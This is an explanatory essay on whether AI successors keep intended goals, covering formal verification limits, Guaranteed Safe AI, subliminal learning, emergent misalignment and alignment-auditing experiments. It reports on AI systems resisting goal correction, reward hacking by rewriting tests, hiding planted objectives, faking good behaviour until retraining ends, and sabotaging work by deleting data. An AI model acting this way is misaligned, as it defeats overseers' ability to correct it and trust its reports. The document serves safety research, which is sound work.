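This exposes an assumption in the tiling proofs, which use the same symbol G for the parent and the successor, as if it meant the same thing to both. A more capable successor should have a better model of the world, and in that model the same sentence may refer to something else, or to nothing. Soares and Fallenstein see a similar weakness in teaching an agent values by labelling items in its world model, because the labels may not survive a change of model. Coherence might help the agent choose a reading that fits its other beliefs and goals. But several readings may fit equally well, and the agent would need information about its builders to know which one they meant.

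### Why a good planner keeps its goal

When a goal stays clear, competent reasoning tends to protect it. According to Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will have certain "basic drives" unless designers counteract them. Bostrom lists protecting one's final goals, which he calls *goal-content integrity*, among the aims that are useful for almost any goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has it later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. This reason applies only to final goals, and the agent will readily drop a means that stops working.

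An agent can have this reason without caring about its own survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may have little use for any particular copy, as long as some successor continues to pursue the same goal. But the parent will see a successor with a corrected goal as a loss, and it will see this more clearly the better it is at predicting consequences. A less capable parent might accept the correction because it failed to foresee how the change would set back its current goal. Better reasoning about means therefore makes an agent's goal harder to change, whether the goal is good or bad.

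An agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. Bostrom notes that it might verifiably adopt the goal of keeping its commitments so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might also discard part of a goal that takes a lot of memory to store and hardly ever matters. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain of paperclips. The maximiser switches because it calculates that this leads to more paperclips, though an agent whose decision theory makes it immune to blackmail might refuse. In all these cases the agent judges the new goal by the old one, so its reasoning does not favour goals that people would endorse.

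Even an agent with a reason to preserve its goal may be unable to do so. A parent AI that trains a neural network as its successor may try to pass on its goal and fail. If an agent whose goal is to make more diamond has an ontological crisis and no longer knows what "diamond" refers to, it can't work out which new goal would lead to more diamond.

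## What verified software shows about proofs and specifications

If good reasoning won't give a successor good goals, someone has to write down what it should do and check that it does. Software engineers have decades of experience with this. In *formal verification*, they write a specification in a logical language and prove that a program meets it. Software checks every step of the proof.

A proof of a program's correctness shows that the program satisfies its specification if certain assumptions hold. These assumptions cover whatever the program relies on, such as the disk, the network and the compiler. If one of them is false, the program may violate its specification even though the proof is valid. The program may also satisfy its specification and still not do what its users want, because the specification itself is wrong.

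### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for both kinds of failure. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent. The researchers studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while duplicating and reordering network packets and making disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, occurred in the others.

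They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied a duplicated packet twice and overwrote newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. The Chapar bug in the table arose because the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets.

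IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification didn't require the feature, but said they had known this. They had set out to prove a standard property called linearizability, which, as they understood it, didn't include carrying out each request exactly once. They responded by adding a comment to the source code. So even experts on distributed systems disagreed about what linearizability requires.

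The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program, which should have checked that anyone who could see a post about a new photo could also see the photo. It checked for the post twice, so the test always passed.

False assumptions about the surrounding system caused far more of the 16 bugs than wrong specifications did. Of the three claims about a successor, these assumptions count against the one about reasoning, because a false assumption is a false premise. But the count may understate specification errors, which are harder to notice. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, whereas neither of the two specification bugs made the existing servers misbehave. The sample is also small. None of the bugs was related to incompleteness.

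Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. This can reveal a requirement that the programmers implemented but forgot to specify, though not one that nobody thought of.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The developers of seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system), publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system. They also have to assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

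The developers' proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. They say this assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

They mention only after this list that they also assume their logic is consistent, which is the assumption Gödel's second theorem concerns. They write that if it were false, mathematics would have a much bigger problem than one kernel. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the earlier assumptions, which "are much more likely to cause problems."

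This supports the view that incompleteness limits the less important part of certification, at least for ordinary software. It is weaker evidence about successors, because the seL4 developers use a logic that mathematicians have studied for decades, and their kernel doesn't have to approve another kernel. A parent AI may know much less about how its successor reasons.

The list doesn't include an assumption that the specification describes what users want, because the proof is valid either way.

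### Getting around a proof

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Muehlhauser, MIRI, 2013) describes an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it could also factor a large number into primes. Cryptographers believe this is too hard in practice, though they haven't proved it, so they called the system "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

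In Rabin's encryption scheme, the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, and sends the user the remainder, 4. The user looks for a number whose square leaves a remainder of 4, and may answer 2 instead of 9. The difference between 9 and 2 is 7, a factor of 77, and with the factors the attacker can read every message. If an answer reveals nothing, the attacker tries again. Rabin correctly proved that decrypting messages is as hard as factoring n, but his proof didn't cover an attacker who gets the user to do the decrypting.

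Proofs can also contain mistakes. Muehlhauser mentions a 2007 digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Other researchers broke the scheme two years later because the proof contained an unnoticed error. Muehlhauser still thinks proofs give more precision than any other method, but he expects a specification of friendly AI to be much harder to get right than one for security, since it requires a lot of philosophy.

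On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not arguing that we need provably safe AI. They think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because any such proof depends on beliefs about the physical world that could be wrong. Their example is the rowhammer attack, in which a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of one it can't access, and the electrical disturbance can alter what that cell stores. According to the computer's circuit diagram, this is impossible.

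The filter in the register example has the same weakness. If it writes 2 and 6, and a disturbance flips the last binary digit of the 2, the register holds 3. The owner loses $1,000, although the proof that the filter never writes a wrong pair is still correct.

Their answer doesn't necessarily conflict with MIRI's earlier interest in proofs. MIRI's essay suggests that when Yudkowsky spoke of provable friendliness, he probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world.

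### When AI systems write the specifications

Verifying software has taken a lot of work. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took more than 20 person-years. The paper introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI systems could do such work. The benchmark has 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a hidden specification written by people in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The AI first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the hidden one. Then it writes a program and proves that the program meets the hidden specification. In 2025 the best systems completed both stages for only one task.

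Thakur and colleagues had people write the hidden specifications because machine-written ones in an earlier benchmark were sometimes so incomplete that a program could pass by always returning zero. The writers spent an average of 25 minutes on each specification and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's.

Even so, about half of CLEVER's hidden specifications appear to be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran the benchmark with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 hidden specifications, and another 13 descriptions with a valid reading that differed from the hidden specification. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The best agent completed both stages for 59 tasks under the original scoring, and for up to 96.2% of tasks where the benchmark's materials were sound.

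In its first attempt at the specification stage, Claude proved that its specification matched the hidden one for 59 tasks. It judged only the hidden specification faulty for 66 others, only its own faulty for nine, and both faulty for one. For 22 tasks, it found that the two specifications were different but defensible readings of the description, and it ran out of time on the last four. These were Claude's own verdicts, but Sosso and colleagues inspected its work, and the CLEVER team confirmed the errors in the final list of hidden specifications.

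Better instructions and examples raised the number of Claude's specifications that counted as defensible from 147 to 157, but the number that matched fell from 59 to 56. When Claude was then asked to write a specification for every admissible reading of the 105 tasks it still hadn't matched, it produced 290, of which only 15 matched. An AI can recognise that a request is ambiguous without knowing which meaning the person had in mind.

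The audit also contains cases close to an AI proving the wrong theorem. Across all the runs, at least one agent proved its specification equivalent to the hidden one on 73 tasks. For five of these tasks, the audit had judged that the hidden specification, or a definition it relied on, was faulty. Lean accepted the proofs because the specifications were equivalent. CLEVER's scoring can also accept a proof that two specifications are equivalent when no program could satisfy either of them.

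*VERINA* (2025), another benchmark for verified programs in Lean, had already pointed out that CLEVER's scoring assumes a correct and complete hidden specification. According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA tries to compare specifications with an AI prover, but this is rarely conclusive, so it otherwise relies on tests. Testing is a looser check, but errors in the reference specification affect it less.

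These results are encouraging for using AI to write proofs, and even to critique specifications. But the agents had an English description, usually only a few lines long, to judge each specification against. A parent AI would need something similar to judge whether G is what people want.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending verification to AI systems that act in the world. The approach needs a *world model*, which predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, and a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, and it plays the same role as the search behind the filter in the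 register example.

This arrangement would reduce the need to trust the AI's reasoning and motives. People would instead have to trust the world model, and the claim that the AI's goals are aligned would become a claim about the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything that humans might want in every context), with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3. Only a level 7 specification would establish the whole claim about goals, while lower levels could at best rule out particular harms.

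A formal specification of safe AI behaviour would be hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a formal definition of harm, which has disputed borderline cases, and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from data about people doesn't remove the difficulty, because most sources of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

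Errors in the world model accumulate, just as the risks of untested self-modifications do. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 10,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the system will stay safe.

### Dickson's critique and the reply

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that the guarantees will only ever apply to simplified models of the world. He notes that verifying the Perseverance rover's landing software ruled out certain bugs but didn't prove that the rover would land safely on Mars. He also thinks a useful model would need unrealistically detailed data about the state of the world. AI may make proofs easier, but in his view many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what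 is safe.

Ammann replies that a model can be cautious without being exact. It might guarantee that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a more conservative controller if they diverge. The 2024 paper explicitly allows probabilistic guarantees, so Dickson's further charge that the proposal's supporters expect a failure rate of zero seems unfair to it.

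She concedes more about specifications. She writes that the approach will often specify which states a system must avoid, not human preferences as a whole, and that it doesn't attempt to solve alignment in general. She considers it unpromising for chatbots but well suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is better understood. She also argues that AI can help people find gaps in a specification by generating surprising counterexamples, and the CLEVER audit gives that argument some support.

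One of her examples shows both the appeal of this narrower aim and its limits. To guarantee that a virus won't infect humans, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body, though it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But a virus that destroyed the world's wheat could pass the same test, because the specification covers human infection and not damage to the food supply.

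A commenter on the post asked how to specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, given that Ammann wants to use the approach on systems that may be able to do so. Ammann's main safeguard is containment. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can't hide a message in its choice of answer, since it can only give that answer or decline. The commenter asked how much economically valuable work could meet this condition. That seems the right question about a successor that does AI research, because research problems seldom have only one acceptable answer.

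Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made this approach a funding area, set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023). In August 2026 ARIA merged it into a broader area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the original remit continues in full, for both future programmes and smaller grants, and that the change affected no active funding.

### From file systems to human goals

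Verification works best when people can state briefly what they want and experts agree on it. A file system should return the data that a user last saved, even after a power failure. Engineers need to settle some details, such as when a file counts as saved, but they can do so by discussing what file systems are for. Nobody has a comparably short statement of human goals that most people would accept. The original descriptions made it possible to recognise errors in CLEVER, but people who disagree about values may not agree on what counts as an error.

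Programmers also make up for gaps in a specification because they understand its purpose. IronFleet's developers made their server ignore repeated requests even though the specification didn't require it. A successor that satisfied the pursuit claim would do the same only if it concluded that doing so served G.

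## Experiments in which goals change while reasoning stays competent

Researchers cannot read a neural network's goal from its weights, so they have to test how the network behaves after its training changes. Several experiments since 2025 have trained networks on narrow, often competent work and then tested how they behaved on other subjects.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the result closest to a parent's problem in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. They have a *teacher* model with some trait produce data unrelated to that trait, filter the data, and train a second model, the *student*, on what is left. EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* describes a test in which the teacher, a GPT-4.1 model that liked owls, wrote only lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists named the owl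 as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal.

Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from *misaligned* teachers, models that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American, these students were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

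In another version of the experiment, a misaligned teacher writes step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers discard solutions that are wrong or visibly misaligned and train a student on the rest. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that the student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Students trained on similar solutions from aligned teachers did not, so mathematics practice alone can't explain the misalignment.

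A parent that checked every solution in this training set would have found correct answers and nothing sinister. But a correct answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a sound proof. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, so a filter that compares final answers would keep the solution. A stricter experiment would train the student only on proofs that a computer had checked line by line. Even this might not stop the transfer, because most theorems have many valid proofs, and the teacher's choice among them could carry information about the teacher.

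### Why the student changes

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, if the teacher and the student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

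A hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. It answers a + b when asked for a number and b when asked how much it likes owls. Suppose this network, the teacher, trains on the owl question until it answers 1. This raises b to 1 and leaves a at 0, so the teacher's answer to the number question also rises from 0 to 1.

The student starts from the same two zeros and trains only on the number question until it too answers 1. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises both to ½. The student's answer to the owl question is now ½, although nobody trained it on owls.

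The same reasoning works for larger networks. Let d be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by approximately Jd. If the student takes a small training step to reduce its squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

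d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever questions the training data contain. If the teacher's change came from a small training step on the owl question, the student's step will, to a first approximation, move the student's answer closer to the teacher's target or leave it unchanged.

The argument doesn't show how large the effect will be, and the overlap can be zero. If the number question depended only on a, the student would learn nothing about owls. The argument also covers only small steps from a shared starting point. In a network with different starting weights, the change that produces the right numbers might have nothing to do with owls. The derivation also leaves out the effect of filtering. A language model can answer the same question in several ways, so a filter that rejects some answers changes what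 the student imitates.

The derivation holds whether or not the teacher's outputs are true, so a student that learns from correct solutions can also become more like its teacher in other respects.

### How much misalignment passes through mathematics

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar transfer in open-weight models. They made each teacher by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as medical advice or critiques of sports plans. Each student started as a copy of the original Llama model and learned from one teacher. An AI judge then scored the student's answers to medical and sports questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

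| Model | What it learned from | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | no further training | 6.7% |
| Student | the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems | 25.6% |
| Student | its own solutions, with the teacher scoring each word | 24.5% |
| Student | correct reference solutions, with the teacher's probabilities for each next word | 21.8% |
| Student | the teacher's harmless-looking answers to general questions | 57.6% |
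| Teacher | harmful answers of one kind | 83.3% |

The students that learned from the reference solutions saw only the correct text supplied with the problem set. The teacher contributed only its probabilities for each next word, but the students' misalignment rate rose to about three times the original. A parent that checked only the text would have missed the source of the change.

The students that wrote their own solutions never trained on the teacher's text. The teacher only supplied the probability it gave to each word they had written. A parent AI could therefore pass on a bad trait by grading its successor's work. In a related test on general questions, Askin and colleagues filtered out misaligned answers before they could affect the student, discarding 15–20% of the samples. After three rounds of training, the student was about as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

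Askin and colleagues also gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, and the students became less misaligned whatever data they trained on. Mathematics problems therefore probably don't cause misalignment by themselves. Training on mathematics passed on much less misalignment than training on general questions, even though each round had 7,500 mathematics problems and only 1,200 general questions.

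The coherence threshold shows that the misaligned answers were fluent and relevant. It doesn't test mathematical ability, so these rates are stronger evidence that conduct changed than that reasoning stayed intact.

### Whether teacher and student need a shared base model

Cloud told IBM that subliminal learning happens only when the teacher and the student come from the same base model, so developers need to worry about it only in a limited number of settings. One such setting is when a parent model trains a new version of itself. If Cloud is right, a successor designed from scratch would be safer in this respect.

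*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a limit. On its account, the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially random and depends on a network's internal structure. In a student with a different structure, the same numbers would be linked to something else, or to nothing.

Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between models that started from different weights. They used small language models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and repeated the number experiment with many training settings. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

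| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

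Among Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would seldom have produced more than 586. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, though it is usually small without one. A parent that built its successor from new starting weights would probably reduce the risk, but these results don't justify treating it as zero. They also concern preferences for animals in small models, and misalignment may not follow the same pattern.

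### Failed replications and long lines of successors

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the original result. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a network with fewer computing resources, in which developers train a small add-on and leave the network's own weights unchanged. In most of the paper's tests, the transfer of animal preferences was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The researchers found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

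Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of a model without this training. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable channel.

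Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training all of a model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Askin and colleagues used LoRA and got misalignment to transfer in Llama 3.1, where animal preferences had not transferred. The failures are still good evidence that the effect is unreliable and that a result for one trait or training method may not carry over to another. Developers still can't safely ignore the effect, because LoRA is a common method and a developer who uses it may not know which traits will transfer.

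In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait lasts through a line of successors. They trained three lines of Qwen models for ten generations. The first model in each line learned from text about owls to prefer them. Every later model was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained only on numbers written by its predecessor. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

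The tiling model predicts that a mistake in the goal will pass unchanged to every successor. In this experiment, the trait faded but was still present after ten rounds of training on data that contained no words. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first models because most of those models' output would pass the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

When the system prompt was removed, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction shared by the owl-loving models. A test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait, which could return with the old prompt.

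### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the bad influence isn't visible in the student's training data. In *emergent misalignment*, the training data are visibly bad, but only in one narrow way, and the model then behaves badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned aligned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and troubling answers to ordinary questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. Askin and colleagues mention endorsements of AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

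Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the change. Models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational didn't change either, so exposure to the flaws isn't enough. The change seems to depend on the assistant supplying dangerous code without an innocent reason. The model may learn something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as how to write the code.

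Bad advice can come from false beliefs, however. If a model trained on harmful medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, it may have lost the knowledge of the safe one, and its reasoning would then have failed as well. Retraining results make this less likely. Askin and colleagues took models they had misaligned on one topic and type of request and fine-tuned them on good answers of another kind. Most such retraining brought misalignment close to zero. Good summaries of sports articles are unlikely to teach a model the medicine it had forgotten, so the model had probably retained that knowledge.

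They also ran an experiment that separates competence from conduct more cleanly. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences, where each task has two answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They labelled one answer aligned, trained the network to give it, then retrained the network to give the other on one type of sequence. They counted an output as misaligned only if it matched the second answer, which excluded mistakes that matched neither.

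The network often switched to the second answer on other types of sequence too. The switch spread further for tasks it had originally learned well. This is some evidence that better performance does not protect a system from such changes. But the comparison covers only six tasks, and neither answer was harmful, since the researchers chose the labels.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is a more realistic source of trouble than deliberate training on harmful answers, which developers usually don't do. It occurs when a model scores well in training in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a test might rewrite the test.

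Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports that reward hacking in reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, can lead to broader misalignment. Askin and colleagues cite work on reward hacking in production training as a further case of subliminal transfer, because a model trained on the data with the cheating episodes removed was still misaligned.

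A model that rewrites a test may be reasoning very well. It has found an effective way to get what the training objective rewards, so the fault is in the objective, as it was in the register example when someone typed 15 instead of 12. A developer who deleted the examples with rewritten tests would fix the visible error but could still pass on the wider misalignment that came with it.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions meant to fix emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers. A model might then pass the usual tests and misbehave only when a conversation resembles its earlier training.

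### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The experiments so far change a network's weights, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write software using a language model with fixed weights and can edit their own Python code, including their tools and working methods. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have had to prove that each edit was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they test each new agent on programming tasks.

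The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, usually one that scores well and has few offspring. The parent studies its test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to implement it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule of accepting only improvements would have ended that lineage.

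After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. The gains also carried over to language models that the system hadn't used during its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

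These are large gains in competence without any proof. But the Polyglot results also show that the test used to choose the best agent can overstate its improvement. On the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, the best agent's score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points, almost a third less. When a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, it partly selects for luck. A valid proof that a change is beneficial doesn't have this weakness, although it depends on its axioms.

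The tests measure programming ability, so agents could become better programmers while their conduct got worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the process could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmarks leave out properties people want. They ran the agents in isolation, monitored their changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour. This is only weak reassurance about successors in general, because the underlying language model never changed and the agents worked only on code.

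In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems remove some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes some, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Each of these abilities makes it harder to rely on tests run beforehand.

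### Habits, personas or goals

Sceptics can object that these experiments don't show a change of goals. A model that names owls more often may have picked up a verbal habit, and one that gives cruel answers may be playing a character.

The objection is strongest for the animal experiments. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), studies that use teachers with a favourite animal can't tell whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of the animal. Nief and colleagues noticed that models trained to love wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal. A wolverine isn't a kind of wolf, which suggests that the models acquired something closer to the word "wolf" than to a love of wolves.

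Research on the mechanism supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer by a *steering vector*, a fixed quantity that shifts a network's internal activity in one direction. The teacher's instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. A constant push towards cats is very different from a plan to bring about a world with more cats.

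Some of the evidence for personas comes from system prompts. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, the preference transferred best when the prompt in both training and testing told the model that it was ChatGPT, with a peak rate of 97.9%. With a prompt of meaningless sentences, the rate never exceeded 10.8%. The trait seems to be tied to a named character. Askin and colleagues cite other research that links emergent misalignment to persona-like directions in a network's activity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model may not have acquired any new aim.

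Cloud and colleagues concede part of this. As EFE reports, they call traits such as a favourite animal simplistic, describe the mechanism as unclear, and say more research is needed on how models might learn complex traits subliminally. Their misalignment results are harder to dismiss as a habit of vocabulary, because a student model fine-tuned only on numbers went on to encourage crime, but they are still consistent with the student having adopted a persona.

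To show that a model had acquired a goal, researchers would have to put obstacles in its way. A system with a goal should look for another route when the first one fails, even in situations unlike its training. Most of these experiments only score a model's answers to questions. The student models that learned from mathematics also gave acceptable answers about three-quarters of the time, which looks more like a mixture of tendencies than steady pursuit of one bad goal.

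The difference between a habit and a goal affects how dangerous a successor would be. Bostrom's argument that a good planner protects its final goal applies only to a system that has one. Askin and colleagues easily retrained the models to behave normally, as one would expect with a habit, although the models had no opportunity to resist. A successor with a goal of its own might notice that retraining was coming and behave well until it was over.

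But the objection doesn't show that good reasoning leads to good conduct. If a habit or a persona determines what a successor does, the pursuit claim doesn't cover its actions, just as it doesn't cover them when a shortcut in the successor's code writes 4 and 4. People who depended on its advice would be harmed either way.

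## How the goals of new models are checked in practice

Developers test how a new model behaves, look through its training data and internal activity for warning signs, and then argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. No laboratory proves that the model reasons soundly or that its goal is what people want.

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, existing models already generate training data for new ones, write research code, monitor AI agents and help assess whether newly trained models are aligned, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). In the worst case described in the paper, the existing models could insert bugs or design flawed experiments, making the next generation less safe.

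### Searching for a planted objective

If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing wrong, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers avoid this problem with an *auditing game*, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to look for it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They taught the model about flaws in these programs and trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth could only question the model and failed. A developer can give its own auditors the weights and training data, but outside researchers can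 often only question the model.

If the builders of this model wrote its goal G as a high score from the reward model, the model pursues G and the goal claim is false, as it was when someone typed 15 instead of 12. If they wrote G as the helpful conduct they wanted the score to measure, the pursuit claim is false. Auditors have to look for the same behaviour in both cases.

In July 2025 Anthropic described three AI agents that take over parts of an audit. The first investigates a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and tools that examine the network's internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of its attempts at the auditing game, according to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations at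 once, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. These rates measure different tasks, but they suggest that the agents were much more useful once a person had decided what to look for. An AI that had to find an unknown fault in its successor would face the same task as the first agent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated.

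Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and audits were harder still when the models had been better trained not to confess. It is difficult to apply any of these success rates to a real release, because a fault there would arise by accident and the auditors wouldn't know whether it was one of the easy kinds.

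### A blind test with three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started with a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage tasks they did for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They compared these copies with two harmless models. The models trained to sabotage did about as well as the harmless ones on several tests of ability, so such tests alone would not have exposed them.

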